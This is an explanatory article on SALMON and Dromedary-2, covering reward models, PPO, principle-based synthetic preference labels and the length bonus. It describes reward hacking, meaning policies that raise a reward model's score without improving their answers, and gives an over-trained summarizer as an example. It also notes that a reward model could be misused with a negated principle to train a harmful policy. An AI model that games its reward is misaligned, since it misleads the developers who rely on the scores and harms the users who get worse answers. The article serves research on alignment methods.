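# SALMON and Dromedary-2: reinforcement learning from synthetic, principle-based preferences

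## Reward models, preference labels and reward hacking

SALMON is a method for training a language model to act as an assistant with very little human feedback. Developers usually pay people to compare a model's answers, tens of thousands of times or more, and then train the model on the results. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) instead used a language model to compare answers according to short written principles. They applied the method to LLaMA-2-70b, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, and called the resulting assistant Dromedary-2. On several benchmarks it scored above LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had built from the same base model using more than a million human comparisons.

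SALMON keeps most of the standard training recipe and changes where the feedback comes from, so the recipe has to come first.

### From base model to reward model

A base model such as LLaMA-2-70b has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. It may reply to a question with more questions, because questions often follow one another in web text. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's researchers did this for LLaMA-2-Chat, then checked 180 examples by hand and were surprised to find that the model's answers were often as good as those written by annotators. They concluded that annotators' time might be better spent judging answers than writing them.

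In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. The prompt, the two answers and the choice make a preference pair. Training produces far more answers than people could read, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict what the annotators would choose. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. It is typically a copy of the language model with the layer that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs the score. Developers then train the policy model, which will eventually answer users, to produce answers that score highly.

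Nobody ever gave the answers numbers, though. The annotators only made choices. The bridge is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which ties the gap between two scores to the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 3 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 2, $e^{-2}$ is about 0.135, and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 1/1.135, or 0.88. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all the preference pairs:

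$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the annotator chose A, the loss on this pair is 0.13 and the scores barely change. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 2.13 and the correction to the gap is about seven times as strong. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

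Reward models predict human preferences only moderately well. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched annotators' choices on 63.2% of the pairs in Meta's own helpfulness test set. Agreement was 80.7% where annotators had marked one answer as significantly better, but 54.7%, not much better than chance, where they had marked the difference as negligible. The errors can also be systematic. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the larger of OpenAI's reward models was biased towards longer summaries in a way that its human labelers were not. When edits improved a summary while shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

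### The PPO objective and its KL penalty

The policy model now trains by trial and error, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. PPO then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored better than expected and lowers it for the rest. It also limits each update: with the clipping threshold of 0.2 that Meta used, an update gains nothing by pushing a token's probability more than about 20% beyond its previous value. The quantity to maximize is

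$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. If the policy has become twice as likely as the frozen copy to write some answer, that answer loses $0.69\beta$ of its reward. In many implementations, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward model's score arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty falls token by token.

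*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing into one way of answering everything, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The penalty can be very small in practice. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set its coefficient to 0.001. Their divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically stayed below 0.1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward difference of 0.1 shifts a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. The researchers suspected that they could have done without the penalty.

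### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without improving the answers. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also uses the term for agents that exploit bugs in their training environment, but an assistant that only writes text would exploit flaws in the reward model instead.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a formal reason to doubt that a reward model can be trained to have no weak points. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can have this relation only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward provides no training signal. The theorem shows that some change to the policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, but it leaves open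 whether PPO will ever find that change.

Experiments suggest that training a policy too hard against a reward model can make its output worse. OpenAI researchers trained summarizing policies to varying degrees against one reward model and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, people's ratings diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually people preferred the summaries with lower scores. For a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, the over-trained policy wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and went on to include swearing and a plea for help.

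Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a stand-in. A large "gold" reward model played the part of the human judges. Smaller reward models trained on its labels, and policies trained against the smaller ones. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

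$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve rises, peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then falls, while the smaller model's score goes on climbing. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, and so a later and higher peak.

Raising the KL penalty does not correct the reward model's mistakes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect as stopping training early: the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that keeping the policy within a fixed distance of its starting point is still the consensus method. It also shows that the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the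 reward model's training data and $K$ is the permitted divergence. Taken at face value, this means that doubling the gain the data can support requires raising $M$ to its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. But the theorem assumes that developers choose the pairs to compare before learning anything about which answers are good, which they do not have to do.

### Fresh comparisons, and how Meta collected them

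The alternative is to ask people to compare the policy's current answers. A reward model learns from one set of answers, but training then pushes the policy towards other kinds of answers, for which the model's scores are less reliable. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. New comparisons of those overlong answers would correct this.

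About once a week, Bai and colleagues collected comparisons on their best current policies, added them to the old data, and trained a new reward model and then a new policy. They also compared two policies trained on datasets of the same size, about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from the original models, while about a third of the other came from the original models and the rest from improved ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the second dataset, so the gain did not come from having more data. Gao and colleagues' formula can be used to estimate roughly how much repeated rounds can help. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total movement into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $b\,d \log k$ to the final gold score. The second round adds $0.69\,bd$ and the fifth only $0.22\,bd$.

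LLaMA-2-Chat is the best-documented case of training on human preferences among openly released models, and it is the baseline that Dromedary-2 aims to outperform. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and marked how much better the chosen answer was. The team used these labels to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They added a margin to the Bradley-Terry loss so that the scores of the two answers would be further apart when the preference was clearer. During PPO, the reward was the safety score if the prompt had a safety tag or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

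The team ran five rounds of RLHF, which produced versions V1 to V5. Until V4 they used only rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the model is fine-tuned on the highest-scoring one. After that they ran PPO on top of rejection sampling. Sun and colleagues describe the procedure as weekly collection "over five iterations", which conflates the five versions of the model with the fourteen weekly batches of comparisons.

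Meta went back to the annotators because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers unlike those it trained on. The team saw no sign of the reward model's scores drifting away from human preferences, and thought the repeated updates might be why. Annotation became harder as the model writing the answers improved, because annotators more and more often saw little difference in quality between the two answers.

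### Principles in place of annotators

Using a language model to do the comparing cuts the cost. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, used it for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI*. They began with a model that RLHF had already made helpful, and had it criticize and rewrite its own answers to harmful prompts according to principles drawn at random from a list of 16. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. This new model wrote pairs of answers, and a separate language model judged which answer in each pair was better under one principle, again drawn at random from 16. They trained an ordinary reward model on those judgments and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The principles affect the labels but aren't part of the reward model's input, which is only the conversation and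 the answer. Some over-trained policies told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles seemed to help, but with this kind of reward model, a rewritten principle has no effect without new labels and new training.

Before SALMON, Sun, Shen and colleagues had already tried to do without human preferences in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), where they built the first Dromedary with a method called Self-Align. In this method, a base model receives 16 principles and five worked examples. For each new prompt, it writes out which principles apply and then an answer that follows them. The base model is then fine-tuned on those answers with the principles removed, so that it learns to answer that way without being shown them. A last step trains it to give fuller answers.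 The whole process takes fewer than 300 lines of human writing. Self-Align produces SFT data and uses no reward model or reinforcement learning.

*SALMON* acknowledges that methods of this kind still performed worse than RLHF, and that earlier RLAIF work had mostly made models safer after RLHF had already made them useful, and so still depended on human preferences. The paper asks whether RLAIF can "fully replace RLHF to align language models from scratch" and improve their general abilities as well as their safety. It says that its results give "a definitive confirmation". Zhiqing Sun, then a student at Carnegie Mellon, did the work during an internship at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, with Yikang Shen, Chuang Gan and five others from IBM Research, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They posted the paper in October 2023 and revised it in April 2024, and it appeared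 at the machine learning conference ICLR that year.

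## How the reward model was trained to read principles

An ordinary reward model learns one standard of quality from its preference pairs and applies it to every answer. Sun and colleagues wanted a reward model whose standard a developer could change by editing a few sentences. Their instructable reward model (called "principle-following" in the paper's first version) takes a list of principles as input along with the prompt and the answer, and its score should depend on all three.

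To teach a reward model to read principles, the training data has to include labels that change when the principles change. If the same answer wins whatever the principles are, as in ordinary preference pairs, the model can ignore the principles and still predict every label. To make labels that change, Sun and colleagues had a language model compare answers on one principle at a time, and then combined the comparisons.

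### Comparing two answers on one principle

The prompts came from *OpenAssistant Conversations*, a dataset that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote in 35 languages. Sun and colleagues kept only the opening prompt of each conversation, 9.8k in total. For each prompt, they sampled two answers from the version of Dromedary-2 that Self-Align had produced, before PPO training. The same model then judged them. It received the prompt, both answers, labeled (A) and (B), and one principle, and had to choose the better answer under that principle. The multiple-choice format comes from *Constitutional AI*, where Bai and colleagues used it to compare answers for harmlessness.

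The judge is a language model, so it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its preference is the difference between the log probabilities of "A" and "B", which can be computed without generating any text. If the judge assigns 80% to "A" and 20% to "B", the difference is $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ in favor of A.

Part of that preference may have nothing to do with the answers, because language models often favor an option for its position in the list. So Sun and colleagues swapped the two answers, asked again and averaged the two results. For answers $y$ and $y'$ and a principle $p$, the score is

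$$d_p = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{A} \mid y \text{ first})}{P(\text{B} \mid y \text{ first})} + \log\frac{P(\text{B} \mid y' \text{ first})}{P(\text{A} \mid y' \text{ first})}\right]$$

and a positive value means that $y$ is better. Suppose that after the swap the judge gives 60% to A, which is now $y'$, and 40% to B, which is now $y$. The second term is $\log(0.4/0.6) = -0.41$, and the average is 0.49. What looked like an 80% preference for $y$ has shrunk to about 62%. If the first position always adds the same amount to the log-odds, the swap removes the bias completely, because the amount enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the bias varies with the order of the answers, some of it survives.

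The judge repeated this for each of ten principles, which are paraphrased here:

| Principle | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| Concise | Answers directly and briefly |
| Honest and Accurate | Gives reliable facts and admits what the AI does not know |
| Ethical | Contains nothing offensive or harmful and endorses no risky activity |
| Natural and Fluent | Reads smoothly, without repetition or awkward phrasing |
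| Specific | Keeps to the subject of the question |
| Educational and Engaging | Teaches the user something accurate and current, and holds their interest |
| Methodical | Works through the steps before reaching a conclusion |
| Multilingual | Uses the user's language |
| Creative | Offers original stories, poems, code and the like |
| Comprehensive | Goes into depth, and covers several sides of a contentious topic |

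Ten principles in two orders for 9.8k prompts come to about 196,000 queries, each of which needs only the probabilities for a single token.

Bai and colleagues had made 182,831 comparisons in this way, but they used one principle for each pair of answers, and all their principles concerned harm. In SALMON's list, only Ethical is mainly about harm. Sun and colleagues say they did not need to start from a model that RLHF had already made helpful, because the policy could learn helpfulness from the other principles.

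That argument relies on the judge recognizing a helpful answer, and the judge was only an SFT model. According to the paper's appendix, it "occasionally struggles to discern the more helpful response", which lowers the quality of the synthetic preferences. Harmlessness seems to have been even harder to judge. When asked directly for the more harmless answer, the same model agreed with human annotators on only 54.3% of the pairs in an Anthropic test set.

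### One label from several principles

Each prompt now has two answers and ten scores. To build a training example, Sun and colleagues drew a random subset of the principles and replaced some of them with negative versions, such as a sentence calling for harmful content in place of Ethical. They then had to decide which answer should count as better under the whole list. Their rule was to follow the single principle with the largest score difference. Write $S$ for the subset, and let $\epsilon_p$ be $-1$ for a negated principle and $+1$ otherwise. Then

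$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in S} |d_p|, \qquad \text{label} = \operatorname{sign}\left(\epsilon_{p^*}\, d_{p^*}\right)$$

The paper gives an example with whole-number scores. The subset of principles is Concise, Ethical and Specific, with Ethical negated. Answer A scores 2, 3 and 6 on them, and answer B scores 1, 5 and 5. A leads by 1 on both Concise and Specific. B leads by 2 on Ethical, but the negation turns this into a lead of 2 for A. This is the largest of the three differences, so A gets the preference label.

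In this example, all three principles favor A after the negation, so adding up the differences or taking a majority vote would have produced the same label as the largest-difference rule. The three methods disagree if Ethical is left in its positive form. The differences are then +1, −2 and +1, so the sum is zero, a majority vote picks A, and the largest-difference rule picks B.

It is easy to construct a sharper case. As an illustration, suppose answer A leads by 3 on Specific and trails by 2 on both Concise and Ethical:

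| | Specific | Concise | Ethical | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference (A minus B) | +3 | −2 | −2 | |
| Largest difference | +3 | | | A |
| Sum | +3 | −2 | −2 | B, by 1 |

Under SALMON's rule, the two smaller differences don't affect the label, which would be the same if they shrank to zero or grew to 2.9. So the reward model never learns from the labels that two moderate faults can outweigh one larger merit. Yet its input includes, alongside the principles, the sentence "A good response should meet all of the above criteria," even though the winning answer in the illustration is worse on two of the three criteria.

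The size of a difference measures how confident the judge is, not how much the principle matters, because it comes from the judge's probabilities. Suppose the judge gives a 99% probability that A is more concise and a 90% probability that B is less harmful. The log-odds are 4.6 and 2.2, so the label goes to A. It would go to A even if B were far less harmful and A only a few words shorter, because brevity is easier to judge. Principles on which the judge tends to be confident will decide more labels than the others. Multilingual may well be one of them, since it is easy to tell when a question in Spanish has been answered in English.

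Going by the largest difference still has an advantage. If the judge's errors are about equally large on every principle, that difference is the least likely to point the wrong way. A plain sum would count much the same merit twice, because an answer that goes into more depth will probably score better on both the "Comprehensive" principle and the "Educational and Engaging" principle. But neither rule lets a developer specify that harmlessness matters more than brevity.

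The largest-difference rule also can't be captured exactly by a reward model that gives each answer a score of its own. Take three imaginary answers to one prompt, with scores on three principles:

| | Principle 1 | Principle 2 | Principle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Answer Y | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Answer Z | 2 | 1 | 4 |

If X beats Y because its lead of 3 on the first principle is the largest difference between them, Y beats Z by 3 on the second principle, and Z beats X by 3 on the third, the preferences form a circle. No set of three scores can reproduce them, since X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X. SALMON's training data has only two answers for each prompt, so a circle like this never appears in it. The reward model still has to trade principles off against each other in some way, which the labels only partly determine and nobody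 wrote down. Sun and colleagues list conflicts between principles among the method's limitations and warn of unexpected results, but they treat this as a difficulty in writing good principles and do not connect it with the labeling rule.

Later work deals with priorities more directly. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained a reward model on principles that can combine several criteria and state which comes first. When they varied the wording, principles with clear priorities and structured rules generally gave better results. For one benchmark, they instructed the model to put factual correctness ahead of length and presentation. SALMON's input, by contrast, is an unranked list. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) replaces written principles with a set of sample preferences, some favoring an answer and others a refusal. As the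 share favoring an answer rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 points, the reward model became steadily more accurate on prompts that deserve an answer and less accurate on prompts that deserve a refusal. A developer can therefore choose the mixture to set a balance between two aims. SALMON's reward model has no way to learn such a balance from its labels.

SALMON's labels also lose information because they record only which response the rule picked, not the margin. A pair decided by a difference of 0.1 counts as much as one decided by a difference of 5. Bai and colleagues instead used the judge's probabilities as training targets. With a target of 60%, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the gap between the two rewards is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, and with a target of 95% it is lowest at a gap of 2.94. When the label records only the winner, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Bai and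 colleagues found that probability targets worked much better than winner-only labels, probably because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. Their judge was a different model, and their reward model was not given the principles, so the advantage may not carry over to SALMON. But it is a reason to suspect that SALMON gave up some accuracy by discarding the margins.

### Negated principles

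Sun and colleagues wrote a negative version of each of the ten principles, which makes twenty sentences. A list can include the positive version of a principle, the negative version or neither, so there are $3^{10} - 1 = 59{,}048$ possible lists with at least one principle.

Negative principles make the reward model less accurate in training if it ignores the content of the principles. If a random half of the principles in the training lists were negative, the deciding principle would favor each answer equally often, and a reward model that used only the prompt and the answers could do no better than chance. If a quarter were negative, such a model could reach at most 75% accuracy. To do better, it has to read the principles closely, because the positive and negative versions of a principle can share most of their words.

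The authors also used negatives because they planned to stop reward hacking later by adding principles that forbid particular behavior. They report that training on negatives makes the reward model understand prohibitions. The paper's direct tests of reward models do not isolate this effect, because none of the tested models was trained on positive principles alone. The positive form of Ethical also includes a prohibition, that the AI "should not participate in or endorse risky activities", so a model trained without any negatives would still have had at least one example to learn from.

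One of the two negative principles that the paper prints is a poor opposite of the original. The Concise principle calls for a direct and succinct answer, so its negative should call for a long-winded one. The negative instead calls for a response that will "circumvent directly addressing the task or providing an answer to the question", which describes an evasive response that can still be very brief.

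In the paper's worked example, the label for a negated principle comes from reversing the score on the positive version, without the judge comparing the answers again under the negative wording. Given two complete answers to a question, one of 50 words and one of 300, the judge would rate the shorter one more concise. If negated Concise then decides the label, the longer answer wins under a sentence that calls for dodging the question, although neither answer dodges it. The reward model may learn to treat that sentence as a request for length, or it may partly confuse length with evasion. Having the judge compare the answers under each negative sentence would have avoided the problem, but it would have doubled the number of queries.

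The negated Ethical principle is awkwardly worded, but it means the opposite of the original. It says the AI should avoid content that is "free from" offensive or harmful material, which amounts to an instruction to be harmful. When this principle decides the label, the reward model is trained to score the more harmful answer higher, as in the worked example, where A wins because it is less ethical.

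Such training need not make the reward model unsafe under ordinary principles. To score harmful answers highly under one principle and poorly under another, it has to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, an ability that is also needed to train a harmless assistant. But whoever writes the list of principles decides which standard the model applies. Anyone with its weights could use the negated principle in reinforcement learning to train a policy towards harm. Sun and colleagues released Dromedary-2 and their code, but Yu and colleagues point out that the reward model's weights and synthetic training data were not available. This makes such misuse harder, but also prevents outsiders from checking how the model handles negated or conflicting principles.

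### The reward model's input and output

The finished training examples look much like ordinary preference pairs with a list of principles attached:

| | Ordinary reward model | Instructable reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | The prompt and one answer | The prompt, one answer and a list of principles |
| Standard of quality | Implicit in its training labels | Written in the list, as far as the model follows it |
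| Produces | One number | One number |

With $P$ for the list, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}, P) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}}, P)\big)$$

Both answers come with the same list of principles, so the reward model can't use the list alone to tell them apart. It can lower the loss only by learning how the principles apply to the answers.

The full version of the input opens with a statement that the model is a reviewer. The answer follows, then the user's prompt, the principles as a bulleted list, and the sentence about meeting all the criteria. The input ends with the unfinished sentence "The quality of the output is". An ordinary language model would continue with a word such as "good", but the reward model produces a score. The network represents the last token as a vector of numbers, computed from everything before it, and the usual linear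 scoring layer turns that vector into the score. Sun and colleagues trained the network with QLoRA, which keeps a compressed copy of the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices, because several 70-billion-parameter models would later have to fit in memory together.

The reward model has a harder task than the judge because it scores one answer at a time on several principles, while the judge compared two answers side by side on one. The labels also don't show which principle decided them. When A wins in the worked example, nothing in the training signal indicates that negated Ethical was responsible and that Concise and Specific made no difference. The reward model can learn this only by seeing the same principles in many other combinations. The paper describes one training example for each prompt, which would make about 9.8k examples.

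Yu and colleagues trained their reward model on 150 principles, compared with SALMON's ten. For each prompt they collected a list of answers, and a consensus of four language models ranked it, so about 4,000 examples contained the equivalent of 173,000 preference pairs. Their reward model, trained by reinforcement learning, writes out its reasoning before it gives scores. On a test with 50 principles that were not in its training data, it ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly. Accuracy fell to 73.2% when they trained on pairs instead of ranked lists, and to 73.9% when the model gave scores without reasoning first. SALMON's reward model was trained on pairs and doesn't write out its reasoning.

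The largest drop, to 62.3%, came from replacing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues describe this variant as resembling SALMON's approach, but the resemblance is loose. Their variant learned to imitate written evaluations, whereas SALMON's reward model learned to produce a number from which the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a preference. A model could do badly at the first task and still do well at the second. The variant also did worse than the language model it was trained from, which scored 71.3% with no training on principles, so the result may be better evidence about imitating evaluations than about SALMON. The results for ranked lists and written reasoning are more relevant, but they too come from a model that writes its scores as text.

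### Preference pretraining

Before training the reward model on these synthetic preferences, Sun and colleagues trained it on 320,000 existing preference pairs, a stage called preference pretraining. Half of the pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of crowdworkers' choices between more and less helpful or harmless answers. The other half came from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which uses Reddit users' votes to determine which of two replies to a post they preferred, although the paper calls these pairs synthetic. Human choices therefore shaped the reward model, though none of them concerned Dromedary-2's own answers.

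SALMON adds public preference data to help the reward model generalize and to prevent reward hacking, and cites LLaMA-2-Chat as the precedent. The synthetic data alone would be a weak basis for learning what makes an answer good, because it has only about 9.8k examples, labeled by a judge that sometimes fails to identify the more helpful answer. Those examples make up only about 3% of the pairs the reward model trained on.

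The public pairs come without principles, so they can teach the model to judge general quality but not to adjust its judgments when instructed. This stage produced an ordinary reward model, which Sun and colleagues also tested by itself. On Anthropic's helpfulness test, it was 71.8% accurate, compared with 72.1% for the finished model with helpfulness principles in its input. The synthetic preferences therefore added almost nothing to the reward model's accuracy, at least on that test.

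## The reinforcement learning run that produced Dromedary-2

After building the reward model, Sun and colleagues trained the policy, starting from the pre-PPO version of Dromedary-2, which had also written and judged the answer pairs. They trained it in July and August 2023, according to the *Dromedary-2 (verbose, v1) Model Card* from the Self-Align team, the IBM and Carnegie Mellon group that made both Dromedary models.

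Suppose a training prompt asks how to start a compost heap, and the policy writes an answer of 400 tokens. The training program draws three principles at random from a list of fourteen and puts them into the reward model's input with the prompt and the answer. Say the reward model gives a score of 1.2. The answer also earns a length bonus of 5 × 400/1024 = 1.95, and a second bonus for being in the language of the question. The KL penalty then takes a little away. If the logarithm of the probability ratio between the policy and its frozen copy is 10 for this answer, the penalty is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. Leaving out the language bonus, whose size the paper omits, the total is 2.95. In general,

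$$R(x,y) = r(x, y, P) + c\,\frac{|y|}{1024} + b\,m(x,y) - 0.02 \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $P$ is the set of three principles, $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, $c$ is 5 for general questions and −2 for reasoning questions, $m$ is 1 if the languages match and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the unstated size of the language bonus.

PPO compares the reward of 2.95 with the reward expected for this prompt, which is estimated by a separate network called the value model. The actual reward minus the expected reward is the advantage. If the value model's estimate is 2.5, the advantage is 0.45, and PPO makes the answer's tokens more likely. Sun and colleagues initialized the value model as a copy of the reward model. They did not discount later rewards, so a score given at the end of the answer counts in full for the first token too.

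They also normalized the advantages across each batch, so doubling every term in the formula would leave the policy's update much the same. The update depends on the terms' relative sizes, and the length bonus is quite large compared with the others.

### Where the prompts came from

| Source | Prompts | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 90,000 | Conversations with ChatGPT that users shared |
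| OpenOrca | 40,000 | Tasks from T0 and FLAN, two collections of existing language datasets |
| Dolly | 10,000 | Prompts by employees of the software company Databricks |
| OpenAssistant | 10,000 | Prompts by volunteers |
| MATH | 7,500 | Mathematics problems |

Sun and colleagues had already used the first four sources for the Self-Align stage. They added MATH to improve the model's mathematical ability. They took only the first message of each conversation and none of the answers, which gave them 157,500 prompts, more than half of them from ShareGPT.

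The synthetic preferences, by contrast, came only from OpenAssistant prompts. For the other 94% of the reinforcement learning prompts, the reward model had to apply what it had learned from those preferences to different material, including mathematics problems. The reward did not include a check on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was right, so a fluent wrong solution would lose reward only if the reward model recognized that something was wrong with it.

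### Fourteen principles, three at a time

The fourteen principles differ from the ten that the judge used for labeling. Five are the same: Honest and Accurate, Ethical, Educational and Engaging, Creative, and Multilingual. Two have new wording. Comprehensive now asks for extensive detail only in "information-seeking tasks", and Natural and Fluent has become Natural Language, which also asks for variety. The remaining seven are new:

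| New principle | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| Consistent Reasoning | Is clear and logically sound, with no self-contradiction |
| Numerical Sensitive | Respects the numbers in the instruction and calculates correctly |
| Analytical Structure | For analysis tasks, opens with a summary, then analyzes numerous key points |
| Vivid | Uses lively, energetic language |
| Privacy Protection | Contains no personal identifying information or external web addresses |
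| Candor | Avoids falsehoods, and explains what is wrong with a question that makes no sense |
| Stand-Alone | Works in text alone, without relying on links, images or videos |

The new list adds a few principles describing how Sun and colleagues would expect a well-aligned assistant to behave. They could add these without collecting new labels because, in their view, the reward model can interpret arbitrary instructions. Half of the principles on the list never appeared in the synthetic preferences, so they would have little effect if the reward model could follow only the ten it was trained on.

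Three of the labeling principles are missing from the new list: Concise, Specific and Methodical. Concise was the only one that asked for brevity, and none of the fourteen replaces it. Analytical Structure and Comprehensive both favor longer answers, before any bonus for length. (Sun and colleagues also wrote three intervention principles against reward hacking, which went into the reward model's input along with the others.)

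The policy does not receive the principles as input. Because the draw changes from prompt to prompt, the policy does best by writing answers that score well on average across the 364 possible draws of three principles from fourteen. If all draws are equally likely, each principle appears in 21% of them, but any particular pair appears together in only 3.3%. The reward model therefore rarely has to score an answer on both Vivid and Candor, for example, and the balance between them comes mostly from averaging the scores of many answers.

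Drawing principles at random may reduce a problem with the labels. Under the largest-difference rule, two moderate faults could never outweigh one larger merit. With random draws, at least one of two given principles appears 40% of the time, so an answer that breaks both will tend to lose reward more often than an answer that breaks only one. This holds only if the reward model lowers its score when its input includes a principle the answer breaks.

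Sun and colleagues drew the Ethical principle more often for red-teaming prompts, which people write to provoke harmful answers. An equal chance for every principle would leave out Ethical 79% of the time, and the reward model might then score an answer to a request for help with a crime on whether it is vivid, creative and in the right language. For the same reason, they drew Consistent Reasoning more often for reasoning prompts, where a contradiction matters more than lively language. They do not say how much more often. It is unclear which prompts counted as red-teaming, since none of the five sources is a red-teaming collection. They list better selection of principles as future work because they found that different principles work for different problems.

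### The bonuses for language and length

Sun and colleagues added two hand-written rewards to make up for the judge's occasional failures to recognize the more helpful answer.

Weak assistants occasionally reply in English to a question in another language. To discourage this, the language bonus gives an answer extra reward if langdetect, an open-source program, identifies its language as that of the prompt. The Multilingual principle sets the same requirement, but it is in only about a fifth of the draws and relies on the reward model's judgment, whereas the bonus applies regardless of the draw. The rule is crude, because a correct answer to an English request for a sentence in Japanese may be entirely in Japanese and would then miss the bonus. Sun and colleagues mention no exception for translation.

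The length bonus is a much broader intervention. It equals the answer's token count divided by the maximum of 1,024, multiplied by 5.0 for general questions and by −2.0 for reasoning questions. On a general question, a 600-token answer gets a bonus of 2.93 and a 300-token answer gets 1.46, a difference of 1.46 in favor of the longer one. On a reasoning question, the longer answer scores 0.59 lower than the shorter one on this term.

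Whether 1.46 is a lot depends on how far apart the reward model's scores usually are. Neither the paper nor the README that the Self-Align team published with its code gives typical scores. Yu and colleagues wrote that the reward model's weights were unavailable, but Sun's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists them with a date of October 13, 2023. The weights' page, *salmon-rm-70b-qlora-delta-v0*, has an empty description. With the weights available, anyone with the hardware can measure the scores, test the model on negated principles, or misuse it with them.

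The Bradley-Terry formula offers a rough scale in the meantime: a gap of 1.46 corresponds to a probability of 81%. So if the training program adds the bonus to the raw score, a 300-token answer to a general question can beat a 600-token answer only if the reward model is more than 81% confident that the shorter one is better. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Extra tokens | Bonus, general question | Confidence the shorter answer needs | Penalty, reasoning question | Confidence the longer answer needs |
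|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 62% | 0.20 | 55% |
| 300 | 1.46 | 81% | 0.59 | 64% |
| 600 | 2.93 | 95% | 1.17 | 76% |

The reward model is probably not that confident very often. With helpfulness principles in its input, it agreed with annotators on 72.1% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. If its probabilities are well calibrated, its average confidence on those pairs is about 72%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.95. On a general question, 194 extra tokens (about 150 words) would make up that gap. This estimate could be too low, because training on winner-only labels can make a reward model overconfident, which would widen its gaps and weaken the length bonus by comparison. Even so, length looks like a major part of what the policy was trained to maximize on general questions.

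The KL penalty would do little to hold it back. At a coefficient of 0.02, a bonus of 1.46 offsets the penalty for an increase of 73 in the log probability ratio. Over 600 tokens, the policy could make every token 13% more likely than the frozen copy does before the penalty outweighed the bonus.

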